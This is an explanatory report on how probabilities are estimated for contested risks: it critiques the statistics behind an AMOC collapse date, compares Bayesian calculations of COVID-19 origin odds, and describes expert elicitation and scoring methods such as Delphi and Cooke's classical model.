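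A reader who accepts the Ditlevsens' equation can still check their interval by simulation. The reader chooses a true tipping date, generates artificial records from the equation, and applies the Ditlevsens' method to each record to get an interval. The share of these intervals that contain the chosen date is the method's coverage. For a 95% confidence interval, coverage should be at least 95% whatever the true date is.

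Morr and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each of three settings. With a true date of 3924 and an A of 0.05, coverage was about 0%. The original program treated every A below 0.1 as 0.1, and when they removed that restriction, coverage rose to 45%.

Those settings are extreme, and the problem seemed to diminish at the values the Ditlevsens had estimated. But the method also failed in a much more ordinary case. With a true date of 2174 and an A of 0.4, about 15% of the artificial records produced an interval that began no later than 2037 and ended no later than 2109. An analyst with one of those records would have announced that the AMOC would probably tip by 2109, at least 65 years before the true date. A valid procedure would miss the true date in no more than 5% of cases, counting errors in both directions.

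### The penalty that worked as a prior

A plausible cause of the failure is a penalty term that the Ditlevsens described only in their supplement. Their formulas divide by A, which makes the calculation unstable when A is small, so they penalized every value of A below 1. The penalty was proportional to 1/A − 1, with a weight of 0.004.

This affects the date because A determines how far away the tipping point is. The distance between the resting level before 1924 and the tipping point is the recovery rate, about 3.06 per year, divided by 2A. With the Ditlevsens' estimate of 0.86 for A, the temperature index has to fall by 1.8°C to reach the tipping point. With an A of 0.4, it has to fall by 3.8°C, which generally takes longer. The penalty discouraged small values of A, and therefore late dates. It influenced both the original estimate and each of the 1,000 simulated estimates used for the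 interval.

In a Bayesian calculation, the analyst multiplies the probability of the data under each value by how plausible that value seemed beforehand (the prior). Subtracting a penalty from the logarithm of that probability has the same effect as lowering the prior. When Morr and colleagues wrote the penalty as a prior, it grew with the number of months in the record, roughly 1,160 since 1924. With that many months, the penalty makes an A of 0.4 about 1,000 times less plausible than an A of 1 before anyone looks at the data, and an A of 0.2 about 100 million times less plausible. The Ditlevsens justified the penalty on computational grounds and offered no evidence about the ocean for these odds.

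The next table compares the results when only the treatment of A changes. Every row keeps the Ditlevsens' equation and their temperature index.

| Calculation | Treatment of A | 95% interval for the tipping date |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, corrected | Original penalty | 2037 to 2109 |
| Same method, original program | No penalty, but no values below 0.1 | 2042 to 2834 |
| Same method, improved program | No penalty | 2042 to 5108 |
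| Bayesian | Original penalty used as the prior | 2039 to 2109 |
| Bayesian | All values from 0.1 to 10 equally plausible | 2050 to 2350 |
| Bayesian | Mild penalty on very small and very large values | 2055 to 2512 |

The Bayesian calculation with the original penalty almost reproduces the published interval, which is good evidence that the penalty made the interval so narrow. The early end of the interval hardly depends on the choice of prior. In the last row, which Morr and colleagues consider the most reliable of the Bayesian results, the median is 2122. So if we accept the equation and this milder prior, there is still an even chance of reaching the tipping point within about a century.

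### What the thermometer record can support

The equation also needs a reliable temperature index. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global warming from the subpolar Atlantic's temperature because they expected that region to warm faster than average, and because a factor of 1.95 best matched a few direct estimates of the current from 1957 to 2004. Earlier researchers had subtracted global warming only once. The Ditlevsens calculated that doing so moves the tipping date to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288.

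Morr and colleagues could not reproduce the calibration. They got a factor of 0.29 or 0.92, depending on how they aligned the direct estimates. They also found that the Pacific at similar latitudes, which has no comparable overturning current, had warmed about 1.02 times as much as the global sea surface. This supports subtracting once, although they do not claim that any single factor is right.

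Gaps in the older measurements are another problem. Ships took few readings in the 19th century, and the compilers of the dataset that the Ditlevsens used filled the gaps with values close to the average. This makes the early record look less variable than the sea really was, so some of the later rise in variance is artificial. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to other datasets and other temperature indices, and one combination gave a date beyond the year 4700. When they accounted for known measurement errors, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to infinity.

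Finally, Morr and colleagues found that the Ditlevsens had averaged areas of different sizes incorrectly when building the index and had counted sea ice as water at −1.8°C. Fixing both mistakes barely changes the date, but the rise in variance and autocorrelation is then no longer statistically significant by the Ditlevsens' own test. This is arguably more damaging than a shift of a few decades, because their procedure calls for estimating a date only after the record has passed that test.

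The Ditlevsens do not appear to have published a reply, although they did answer questions from Morr and colleagues about how they had chosen the penalty. The journal's *Peer Review File* suggests how they might reply. When one referee objected that the straight-line assumption affected the interval, the Ditlevsens called this the Achilles' heel of every confidence interval, since one can calculate confidence within a model but not the model's reliability. That is a fair answer to the criticism based on the cubic equation, provided that readers learn how much depends on the model. It doesn't excuse poor coverage, which is a failure within the model. Two of the three referees mentioned that they were not statisticians, which may be why nobody questioned the penalty.

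Another referee asked why the Ditlevsens had not tried the method on a simulated collapse, where the date is known. They replied that they had found no suitable simulation. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra soon produced one with the Community Earth System Model, described in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024). According to Ben-Yami and colleagues, the method could not date that collapse accurately from most 150-year stretches of the simulation. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports a similar problem in 50,000 simulated records that ended in tipping. Until shortly before the event, these records could not be distinguished by the usual warning signs from records that never tipped.

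### What large climate models add

Climate models calculate the movement of water, heat and salt instead of extrapolating one temperature index, so they offer a largely separate line of evidence. None of the models behind the latest assessment by the IPCC, the UN climate panel, showed an abrupt collapse before 2100. One study tested 34 models with extreme warming and added fresh water, and the AMOC weakened in all of them but collapsed in none. Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, took this as a strong sign that the AMOC is not near a tipping point now.

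Most simulations, however, stop in 2100. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined some that continue to 2300 or 2500. David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, reports in climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* that the team estimated the AMOC would eventually shut down in 70% of the models under high emissions, 37% under intermediate emissions and 25% under low emissions. These shares include gradual declines as well as tipping, and are partly extrapolated because many models have no long simulations.

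The models are the ones that research centers happened to build and run, and some of them share computer code. Reading 37% as the chance that the real AMOC will shut down under intermediate emissions would be reasonable if they were instead a random sample from a population in which the real ocean was equally likely to be any member. With the existing models, the percentage can change without any change in the Atlantic. Suppose that 7 out of 10 models collapse, and that 5 of those 7 use the same ocean code. Counting each model separately gives 70%, but counting the five as one gives 3 out of 6, or 50%.

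Errors shared by the models are a bigger problem. If all of them make the AMOC too stable, as some oceanographers suspect, adding more models of the same kind will not correct the share. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* gives the likelihood of a related event, an abrupt cooling of the subpolar gyre, as 45.5% from one generation of models and 36.4% from the next. These percentages match 5 and 4 models out of 11. If they were calculated this way, reclassifying a single model would change the reported likelihood by about 9 percentage points.

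A probability from one model has a clearer meaning. Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm*, ran many simulations with the same simplified climate model, dropped those farthest from a collapse and started new ones from those closest to it. They then corrected for this selection to estimate how often random weather would make the circulation collapse in the model, at several carbon dioxide levels and under several emissions scenarios. The results are probabilities for the model, and they would apply to the Atlantic only if the model represented it correctly.

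Philip Holden of the Open University and colleagues ran large sets of climate simulations with different assumptions about meltwater from Greenland. They estimated a 10% to 23% chance, depending on how much meltwater they assumed, that a collapse is already locked in, meaning that it would happen even if warming stopped today (Thorsson 2026, *AMOC collapse may already be locked in, new study suggests*). Under the highest emissions, that chance reaches 80% by 2100.

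But other studies find that meltwater matters less. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater in a strongly eddying ocean* (2026) reports a small effect this century in a model detailed enough to simulate ocean eddies, and *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reaches a similar conclusion. Holden's range therefore shows how his results respond to one uncertain input, and the true chance could easily lie outside that range.

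### How a 51% weakening became a chance of collapse

Portmann and colleagues (2026) looked across models for a relationship between conditions that scientists can observe now, such as temperature and saltiness in key regions, and how much the AMOC weakens later. They then used real observations to pick out the most credible projections. Under intermediate emissions, the raw models projected a weakening of 32% by 2100, plus or minus 37 percentage points. The adjusted projection was 51%, plus or minus 8 percentage points.

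Portmann and colleagues' method predicted left-out models better than the alternatives they tried. That tests how well the method predicts other models, but the narrow range also assumes that the same relationship holds in the ocean. A year earlier, Bonan and colleagues had used a different relationship and projected a weakening of 18% to 43% across all emissions scenarios, so the two ranges barely touch. No part of Portmann's range reaches the 80% drop that counts as a collapse, and the study did not calculate the chance of one.

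Around the same time, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told the *Guardian* that the likelihood of a shutdown was "more than 50%", his own judgment based on several studies. Channel 4 News then reported that scientists put the chance of a catastrophic slowdown by 2100 at over 50%, apparently combining his figure with the study's projected 51% weakening. CNN correctly reported that the study projected the current would slow by more than half.

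climatetippingpoints.info links Rahmstorf's figure to the study by Drijfhout and colleagues. If emissions end up between the intermediate and high scenarios, the share of models that shut down lies between 37% and 70%, and the midpoint is just over 50%. Getting from there to a real-world chance requires the assumption that model shares are probabilities. The television audience heard a number that had passed through that assumption, lost its time scale of several centuries, and become attached to a study of something else.

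### Wide uncertainty is not low risk

Morr and colleagues conclude that nobody should give the public or policymakers a specific time frame for a collapse. They also write that their analysis does not rule out a collapse or weaken the case for cutting emissions now. Ben-Yami and colleagues separate the claim that the AMOC has become less stable from the claim that it will collapse by a particular date. The evidence for the first claim holds up when they allow for errors in the data, at least for the more robust indicators, because it requires only a comparison of the present with the past. Estimating a date also requires a correct equation, a known threshold and a forecast of emissions. Boers and Ben-Yami have continued to study whether the AMOC is becoming less stable, including in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025), which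 they wrote with others.

*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) challenges the view that the current has already slowed, so the evidence for past change is still disputed. But a current can lose stability before it loses much strength, so a lack of slowing would not settle whether a collapse is near.

Discarding the interval of 2037 to 2109 removes a reason to expect a collapse this century, but also any assurance that the current will last until 2037. When the Ditlevsens' paper came out, Rahmstorf defended it as one of several lines of evidence that the tipping point was closer than scientists had thought, and said that people would want to rule out the risk of a collapse with 99.9% certainty. Neither the fitted equations nor the climate models can show that the chance of a collapse is below one in a thousand, as that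 standard requires.

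## Why do calculated odds on the origin of COVID-19 differ so widely?

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, came to doctors' attention in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. It may have passed to people from an infected animal, perhaps at Huanan Seafood Market, where traders sold live wild mammals. Or it may have escaped from a Wuhan laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses, either as researchers had collected it or after they had modified it.

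Each hypothesis has something obvious in its favor. Researchers traced the 2002 SARS outbreak to civets in Guangdong's live-animal markets, and the civets had probably caught the virus from bats. *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* calls a similar route feasible for the new virus, although nobody has identified the animal. In favor of a laboratory origin, Andrew Levin (2025) points out in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* that Wuhan's laboratories led the world in research on bat coronaviruses and did much of it at the second-lowest of four safety levels.

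Levin, an economist at Dartmouth College, calculated that the evidence favors a laboratory leak by 14,900 to 1. In 2021 a joint team of Chinese and international experts convened by WHO had called a leak "extremely unlikely", which Levin translates as odds of at least 100 to 1 for an animal origin. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1.5 million. Different starting points can't explain most of that gap. Someone who began at 100 to 1 for an animal origin and accepted Levin's reading of the evidence would finish at 149 to 1 for a laboratory leak.

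### How small disagreements multiply

All these calculations multiply the analyst's starting odds, or prior odds, by one Bayes factor after another:

final odds = prior odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor n

Suppose that two analysts start at even odds and consider the same five findings. One thinks each finding is twice as probable under a laboratory origin as under an animal origin, and ends at 32 to 1 for a laboratory, or a 97% probability. The other thinks each finding is only two thirds as probable under a laboratory origin, and ends at 7.6 to 1 for an animal, or a 12% probability of a laboratory. Their final odds differ 243-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) because they disagree threefold about each finding. It is easy to disagree that much about one finding. For example, one analyst might give it a probability of 60% under a laboratory origin and 30% under an animal origin, while the other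 gives it 40% and 60%.

Errors in random directions partly cancel. If each of the five factors were equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, the final odds would usually be off by only a factor of three. The full 243-fold error requires all five to be wrong in the same direction, which one would expect from an analyst who already favors an answer.

Multiplying the factors is also wrong unless each one allows for the evidence already counted. Five unrelated findings with a factor of 4 each give a combined factor of 1,024. But if one of them always produces the other four, the correct combined factor is 4.

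The COVID-19 evidence has many such overlaps. Vendors at the Huanan market fell ill, and investigators found traces of the virus on surfaces there. Sick vendors would have contaminated those surfaces wherever they had caught the virus, so an analyst who has already counted the vendors should give the surfaces much less weight. Wuhan was also a center of coronavirus research, and a laboratory there had plans to modify such viruses. Plans like that are to be expected at a research center, so an analyst shouldn't give each of these two facts full weight either.

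### One jump into humans or two?

The best-documented correction in this dispute concerns how many times the virus jumped into people. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* (Pekar, Magee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 787 virus genomes sampled by 14 February 2020. The genomes fell into two lineages, A and B, which differ at only two of roughly 30,000 positions. Lineage B made up about 65% of the genomes, including all 11 from people directly linked to the market. Lineage A matches related bat viruses at both positions and so looks older, but lineage B was detected first.

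Pekar and colleagues proposed that lineages A and B entered humans separately, within weeks of each other. This would fit a market with several infected animals. A laboratory accident would have to infect people twice with slightly different viruses, which seems less likely, though not impossible.

To test the idea, they simulated 1,100 epidemics that each began with one infected person. The virus spread through a network of contacts and mutated, and they built a family tree from the simulated cases. In 47.5% of the epidemics, the tree began with a burst of at least 100 branches from one sequence, as both real lineages do. But if A or B came first, only 0.5% produced a tree like the real one, with two bursts of broadly similar size, two mutations apart, and nothing in between. The resulting Bayes factor was about 60 in favor of two introductions, which they called strong support.

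Two ways of working out which lineage was the ancestor gave conflicting answers. Using the human genomes alone, B had a probability of 81% and A less than 2%. Adding a reconstructed ancestor based on related animal viruses raised A to 77% and lowered B to 8%. Yet the Bayes factor hardly moved, from 60.0 to 61.6, because the formula gives the same weight to trees that start with A and trees that start with B. A reader might take the two similar factors as a sign of robustness, even though the calculation could not reflect the conflict.

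### From 60 to 4, and then below 1

Angus McCowan, writing under a pseudonym on the comment site PubPeer, reported three errors in the calculation, which he describes in *Purported quantitative support for multiple introductions of SARS-CoV-2 into humans* (2025). A syntax error made the program miss many single-introduction epidemics that matched the real tree. A faulty normalization inflated the probabilities for two introductions, and another mistake counted some of them twice. Pekar and colleagues published a correction, which Gilles Demaneuf's *Debunking Two Introductions Claims* dates to October 2023. The correction raised the share of matching single-introduction epidemics from 0.5% to 3.1% and lowered the Bayes factor to 4.3. For a reader who started at even odds, the probability of two introductions dropped from 98% to 81%.

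McCowan then raised a more basic objection, that the calculation sets fewer conditions for two introductions than for one. The corrected calculation gives two introductions a probability of 22.6%, the chance that both simulated epidemics begin with a large burst (47.5% × 47.5%). It does not require the two lineages to be similar in size or to differ by two mutations, although the single-introduction epidemics had to meet both of these conditions too. Michael Weissman (2025), in *Bayesian Re-Analysis of the Phylogenetic Topology of Early SARS-CoV-2 Case Sequences*, compares this to a burglary in which a witness saw a blue Toyota. A detective who asks whether one suspect drives a blue Toyota, but only whether the other drives a car, will tend to blame the second suspect.

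The size condition is hard to meet because chance strongly affects the first days of an epidemic. When cases double every three and a half days, a lineage that falls just over four days behind ends up too small. Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, compared the simulated epidemics in pairs, as if both had started on the same day, and found that only 18.2% of the pairs were close enough in size. He also estimated at most a 19.3% chance that two viruses jumping from animals would differ by exactly two mutations, under a range of plausible assumptions about how varied the animal viruses were.

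McCowan instead ran 110,000 new simulated epidemics and combined them in pairs. He first added only the size condition, then added the others while varying the time between the lineages' common ancestor and each jump into humans.

| Calculation | Probability of a matching tree from one introduction | Probability from two introductions | Bayes factor for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pekar and colleagues, corrected | 3.1% | 22.6% | 4.3 |
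| McCowan, with the size condition | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| McCowan, with all the conditions | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.25 at most |
| Weissman, with size and two mutations | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.26 |

The factors in the first three rows also include a weighting for which lineage probably came first, so they are not simple ratios of the two percentages. A factor of 0.25 favors a single introduction by 4 to 1. The factor therefore fell 240-fold from the published 60 without any added genomes, a change about as large as in the example of five threefold disagreements.

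The new figures also depend on assumptions. McCowan assumed that the virus mutated at the same rate in animals as in people and that natural selection favored neither lineage. Both recalculations also keep the original model of how the virus spread, and Weissman doubts parts of it. For instance, the simulations sampled about 7,500 genomes each, while the real data contain 787, and a smaller sample is more likely to miss an intermediate virus. Weissman accepts that two introductions remain possible, and someone who started at even odds and applied his factor would give them a probability of about 20%.

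Pekar's team accepted the coding errors but does not seem to have answered the objection about unequal conditions. In *Recently reported SARS-CoV-2 genomes suggested to be intermediate* (2025), Pekar, Moshiri and colleagues examined two newly published genomes that looked intermediate between lineages A and B, and concluded that they had descended from one of the two. They also found again that the mutation rate was hard to reconcile with a single ancestor in humans. This is an independent argument for separate introductions, but it doesn't restore the Bayes factor.

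The number of introductions is also only indirect evidence about the origin. If, for illustration, a market origin led to two introductions half the time and a laboratory origin did so 5% of the time, a factor of 60 in favor of two introductions would become a factor of only 7.7 in favor of a market origin. The corrected 4.3 would become 2.3, and McCowan's 0.25 would become about 1.5 in favor of a laboratory origin. Using the original 60 directly in a calculation about the origin would therefore have overstated the evidence for a market, even if 60 had been correct.

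### Levin's four factors

Levin compared an accidental leak of a *chimera*, a virus that researchers had assembled from parts of others, with transmission from an infected wild mammal. He asked how probable four features of the outbreak were under each hypothesis:

- It began in China, which he judged 2.3 times as probable under a leak, based on where bats live and where scientists study their viruses.
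- Within China, it began in Wuhan. He put this factor at 20, drawing on where the wild mammals sold for food came from.
- Early patients with no known link to the market were spread over the city and over time in a particular pattern, for a factor of 27.
- The infections among the market's own vendors also followed a particular pattern, for a factor of 12.

These factors multiply to odds of about 14,900 to 1 for a leak. Levin reports that the conclusion holds under alternative versions of the statistical analysis, and it is less sensitive to errors in its factors than the five-factor example was. If every factor were three times too high, the odds would still be 184 to 1 for a leak. Even odds would require every factor to be too high, by elevenfold on average.

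But such errors could have a common cause. The last two factors come from the same outbreak investigation. Levin calculates both given that the outbreak was in Wuhan, but does not make the vendor factor depend on the pattern among other patients. If doctors overlooked certain kinds of patients, that could distort both factors. In the extreme case where the vendor pattern added no new information, the total would fall to about 1,240.

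Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discussed Levin's paper in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*. Asked whether the paper should convince a sensible person of a laboratory leak, he answered "I don't know." He said he had not studied the biology, but he saw two general difficulties, neither of which concerned the prior odds. First, "lab leak" and "market" are *composite hypotheses*, which means each combines several stories that predict different evidence. Second, somebody has to choose which facts count as data.

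The bundling can change a factor greatly. Suppose that the pattern among unlinked patients has a probability of 1% if the virus jumped at the market and 27% if it leaked from a laboratory, which gives a factor of 27 for a leak. Now suppose that the virus was equally likely to have jumped from an animal somewhere else, and that the pattern would have a probability of 27% in that case too. The probability of the pattern given any natural origin is then 14%, and the factor for a leak drops to 1.9. Weissman, who thinks a laboratory origin is much more probable, commented under Gelman's post that Levin's analysis was specifically about the market. In his own calculations, Weissman separates the market from other natural routes, and modified from unmodified viruses.

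Choosing which data to use is just as difficult, because a genome has thousands of features that could seem surprising. SARS-CoV-2 has a *furin cleavage site*, a short stretch that helps it enter cells in the human airways. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, summarizes the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin's argument that this site points to a lab leak. Deigin argues that no other known virus in its immediate family has such a site, and that Wuhan scientists and American colleagues had proposed inserting them into bat viruses in a grant application two years before the pandemic. One of Gelman's commenters replied that any particular hand of cards is very improbable, although every deal produces one. That reply works only if nobody specified the hand in advance, and the two sides disagree about how close the grant application came to specifying this site. Weissman considers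 the site real evidence but thinks that advocates of a leak often overstate it.

### What the market cases can show

The case for the market rests largely on a companion to the Pekar study, in which Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped where early patients lived. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who worked on the companion study, writes in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak* that the homes of the earliest patients were centered on the market. The team also tested whether chance or biased collection of cases could have produced this pattern.

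Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, argues that the virus was already circulating elsewhere in Wuhan. Only 35 of the 155 mapped patients had a known link to the market. In a later outbreak around Beijing's Xinfadi market, nearly every patient had such a link, even though the virus had been in Beijing before. Weissman concedes that health officials in Beijing found a much larger share of all infections. This matters because a patient infected through one or two other people will appear unlinked to the market if those people had mild illness and never saw a doctor.

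Weissman also cites the virologist Jesse Bloom's analysis of the market swabs, in which traces of SARS-CoV-2, unlike those of several other animal coronaviruses, did not tend to occur together with the DNA of suspected host animals. He writes that his paper concerns the market and "has no direct relevance to other zoonotic theories", meaning other routes from animals to people.

### A debate for $100,000

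The most elaborate attempt to have outsiders weigh the whole case was a bet on a debate. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayesian calculation to disputed questions. He offered $100,000 to anyone who could defeat one of its conclusions in a debate. Rootclaim had favored a laboratory leak. Peter Miller, a programmer who was more than 90% sure that conclusion was wrong, accepted and staked the same amount, a large part of his savings.

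According to Alexander, the two agreed on two judges, one with a background in bacteriology and immunology and the other an applied mathematician. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, in which both sides argued for an hour and a half and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Deigin stood in for Wilf in the session on genetics.

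Miller thought there was an 80% chance that a fair-minded person would favor an animal origin. He therefore put his risk of losing both judges at 20% squared, or 4%, if their votes were independent. But the judges would hear the same arguments from the same people. If a poor performance by Miller would have swayed both, the risk was closer to 20%. This is the same kind of calculation as the one at the start of this section, with the same danger of treating dependent events as independent.

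Many of the exchanges show how one assumption can determine a factor. Miller argued that the virus could not have been spreading for long before the first known market case. Infections doubled every three and a half days, so a start four weeks earlier would have meant 256 times as many, and hospitals would have noticed. Wilf answered that the virus might have spread more slowly at first. If infections had doubled only once a week, four extra weeks would have meant 16 times as many.

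Both judges ruled for Miller. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf complained that the procedure had rewarded exaggeration. He wrote that Rootclaim had deliberately allowed for the best version of the opposing case, so it never gave evidence an extremely low probability under an animal origin. He said Miller had used extreme numbers, and that judges who could not settle a point would end up with "some average of the two".

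The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. Suppose one side claims a factor of 10 for a laboratory and the other claims 10,000 for an animal. A judge who splits the difference by taking the geometric mean arrives at about 32 to 1 for an animal, without having learned anything about the virus. The judges may instead have found Miller's arguments better. Alexander wrote in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had convinced him the most extreme odds were "100% trolling", and apologized for having presented them as a serious calculation. Cautious estimates can also be wrong, since an analyst who never allows a factor above 10 will understate any evidence stronger than that.

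### How official bodies worded their conclusions

Governments and WHO have mostly avoided giving odds. WHO's advisory group, which leaned towards spillover from animals in its 2025 report, gave no probability. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency, which had been undecided, said that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It gave this judgment with "low confidence", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the conclusion.

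Other US agencies had already disagreed in assessments made public by 2023. The FBI favored a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy did so with low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural exposure to an infected animal, also with low confidence. Nobody can convert these assessments into a combined probability, because "more likely" can mean any probability above 50%. The assessments may also not be independent, because the agencies share some of their intelligence.

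German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%. That is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, much lower than Levin's figure.

### Records that could still settle it

According to Weissman's 2026 article, on 3 January 2020 China's central government ordered anyone holding patient samples to destroy them or send them to designated institutions. As a result, WHO had no access to samples from Wuhan patients. Any surviving samples could show whether people far from the market were infected in November 2019, and with which lineage.

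A complete list of cases would also help. The WHO-China report counted 174 patients who fell ill in 2019, while the *South China Morning Post* reported that unpublished government records showed 266, the first of them on 17 November. The difference is 92. Coincidentally, the WHO-China team had also selected 92 patients from some 76,000 earlier illnesses for closer review and decided that none had COVID-19. Wilf and Miller argued over "92 cases" in their debate, and it is unclear whether they always meant the same people. Patient identifiers would quickly resolve this.

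Chinese investigators tested 457 samples from 188 animals at the market and found no virus. But according to Alexander, the authorities had the market's animals killed without testing any raccoon dogs, a species that can catch and transmit SARS-CoV-2. An archived sample from an infected animal, with a virus closer to the ancestral form than any found in people, would be very strong evidence for a natural origin, and a laboratory record of a nearly identical virus, dated before the outbreak, would be equally strong evidence for a leak.

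The absence of these records is much weaker evidence. A government might hide a laboratory accident, but it might also hide a failure to police the wildlife trade, so the Bayes factor depends on how much more probable secrecy is in one case than in the other. Some of the evidence can no longer be collected. After the SARS outbreak, researchers found antibodies in 8 of 20 wild-animal traders at one market and in only 1 of 20 vegetable sellers. Nobody reported a comparable survey of Wuhan's animal traders in early 2020, and most of them have probably had COVID-19 by now.

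## How are expert judgments collected, combined and scored?

Researchers usually get probabilities from experts through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining them. The organizers decide who answers, what the experts see beforehand, how to merge the answers and whether to reward accuracy. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of catastrophic hazard. They found no best method but wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more often. They also complained that people who study human extinction often cite badly made estimates when better ones exist.

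### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers separately and gives reasons. The coordinator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After a few rounds, once the answers stop changing, the coordinator reports the median and the remaining spread. Anonymity makes it easier for junior researchers to contradict famous ones, and for famous researchers to change their minds.

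In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, but the highest final answer was only about twice the lowest. Nobody could check the result, and the narrowing alone is weak evidence that it was right. If five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and each moves halfway to the median after seeing the list, the spread halves and the median stays at 5%, although nobody has learned anything about the risk.

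The combined estimate also depends on how the organizers combine the answers. The median of the original five answers is 5%, but their average is 13.6%, mostly because of the two highest. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 6.6%. A headline that "experts put the risk at 5%" therefore reflects a choice of formula as well as the experts' opinions.

Delphi studies are slow, and experts drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a newer version of the method in which generative AI helps build consensus, which may shorten the process.

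### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, thought that experts' influence should depend on how well they perform. In his *classical model*, experts answer both the real questions and test questions to which only the organizers know the answers. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

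These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With 20 test questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The *calibration score* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the ideal by luck. To calculate it, the organizers take the observed share *s* and the expected share *p* for each band and compute

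2 × number of questions × sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

They then look up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). An expert with counts of 2, 8, 7 and 3 scores about 0.27. An expert with 5 in every band scores about 0.00014, because half of the true answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only a tenth should have.

An expert could stay well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model includes an *information score*, which is higher when the expert's probabilities are more concentrated. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. If the first expert above has an information score of 1.2 and the second, with much narrower ranges, has 2.4, the first still gets nearly 1,000 times the weight. The organizers use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

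The weights are useful only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. A glaciologist who estimates recent ice loss well probably knows something relevant about future ice loss. Relevant test questions are much harder to write for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

### What climate scientists have estimated

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists about possible major changes in the AMOC, the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and El Niño. The scientists gave a range of probabilities for each change at several levels of warming. Kriegler and colleagues used these ranges to calculate a lower limit for the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes. The limit was 16% for warming of 2 to 4°C above the temperature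 in 2000, and 56% for warming of more than 4°C.

Asking for ranges lets a scientist answer "somewhere between 5% and 60%" without inventing a precise figure. But the lower limits summarize what the scientists believed, so they would be too high if most of the scientists made the same mistake.

*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber et al., 2019) applied Cooke's model to the judgments of 22 ice-sheet experts. At 2°C of warming, the weighted median estimate of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2100 was 26 centimeters, with a 5% chance of more than 81. At 5°C, the median was 51 centimeters, with a 5% chance of more than 178. Adding mountain glaciers and the expansion of warmer water raised the upper figure for total sea-level rise at 5°C above 2 meters.

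The organizers also asked how the ice sheets' responses might be linked, since a process that speeds up melting in one place may do so elsewhere. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by about 15%. The upper limit of 178 centimeters is more useful to a coastal engineer than the median, but harder to check. The test questions can show whether experts' ranges are generally too narrow, but not whether their upper limit is right for an ice sheet in a climate that nobody has observed.

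### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records on questions about the near future.

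*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organizers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two teams that don't communicate, and ask both teams the same question. The closer a forecaster comes to the other team's median, the larger her prize. If she expects the other team to research the question carefully, her best plan is to do the same.

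A forecaster who is rewarded for matching another team's answer could expect that team to be lazy. Karger and colleagues give the example of forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Forecasters can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If the prize depends only on matching, all three answers are stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that everyone knows at least one forecaster always works hard, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where well-informed people disagree by factors of 100.

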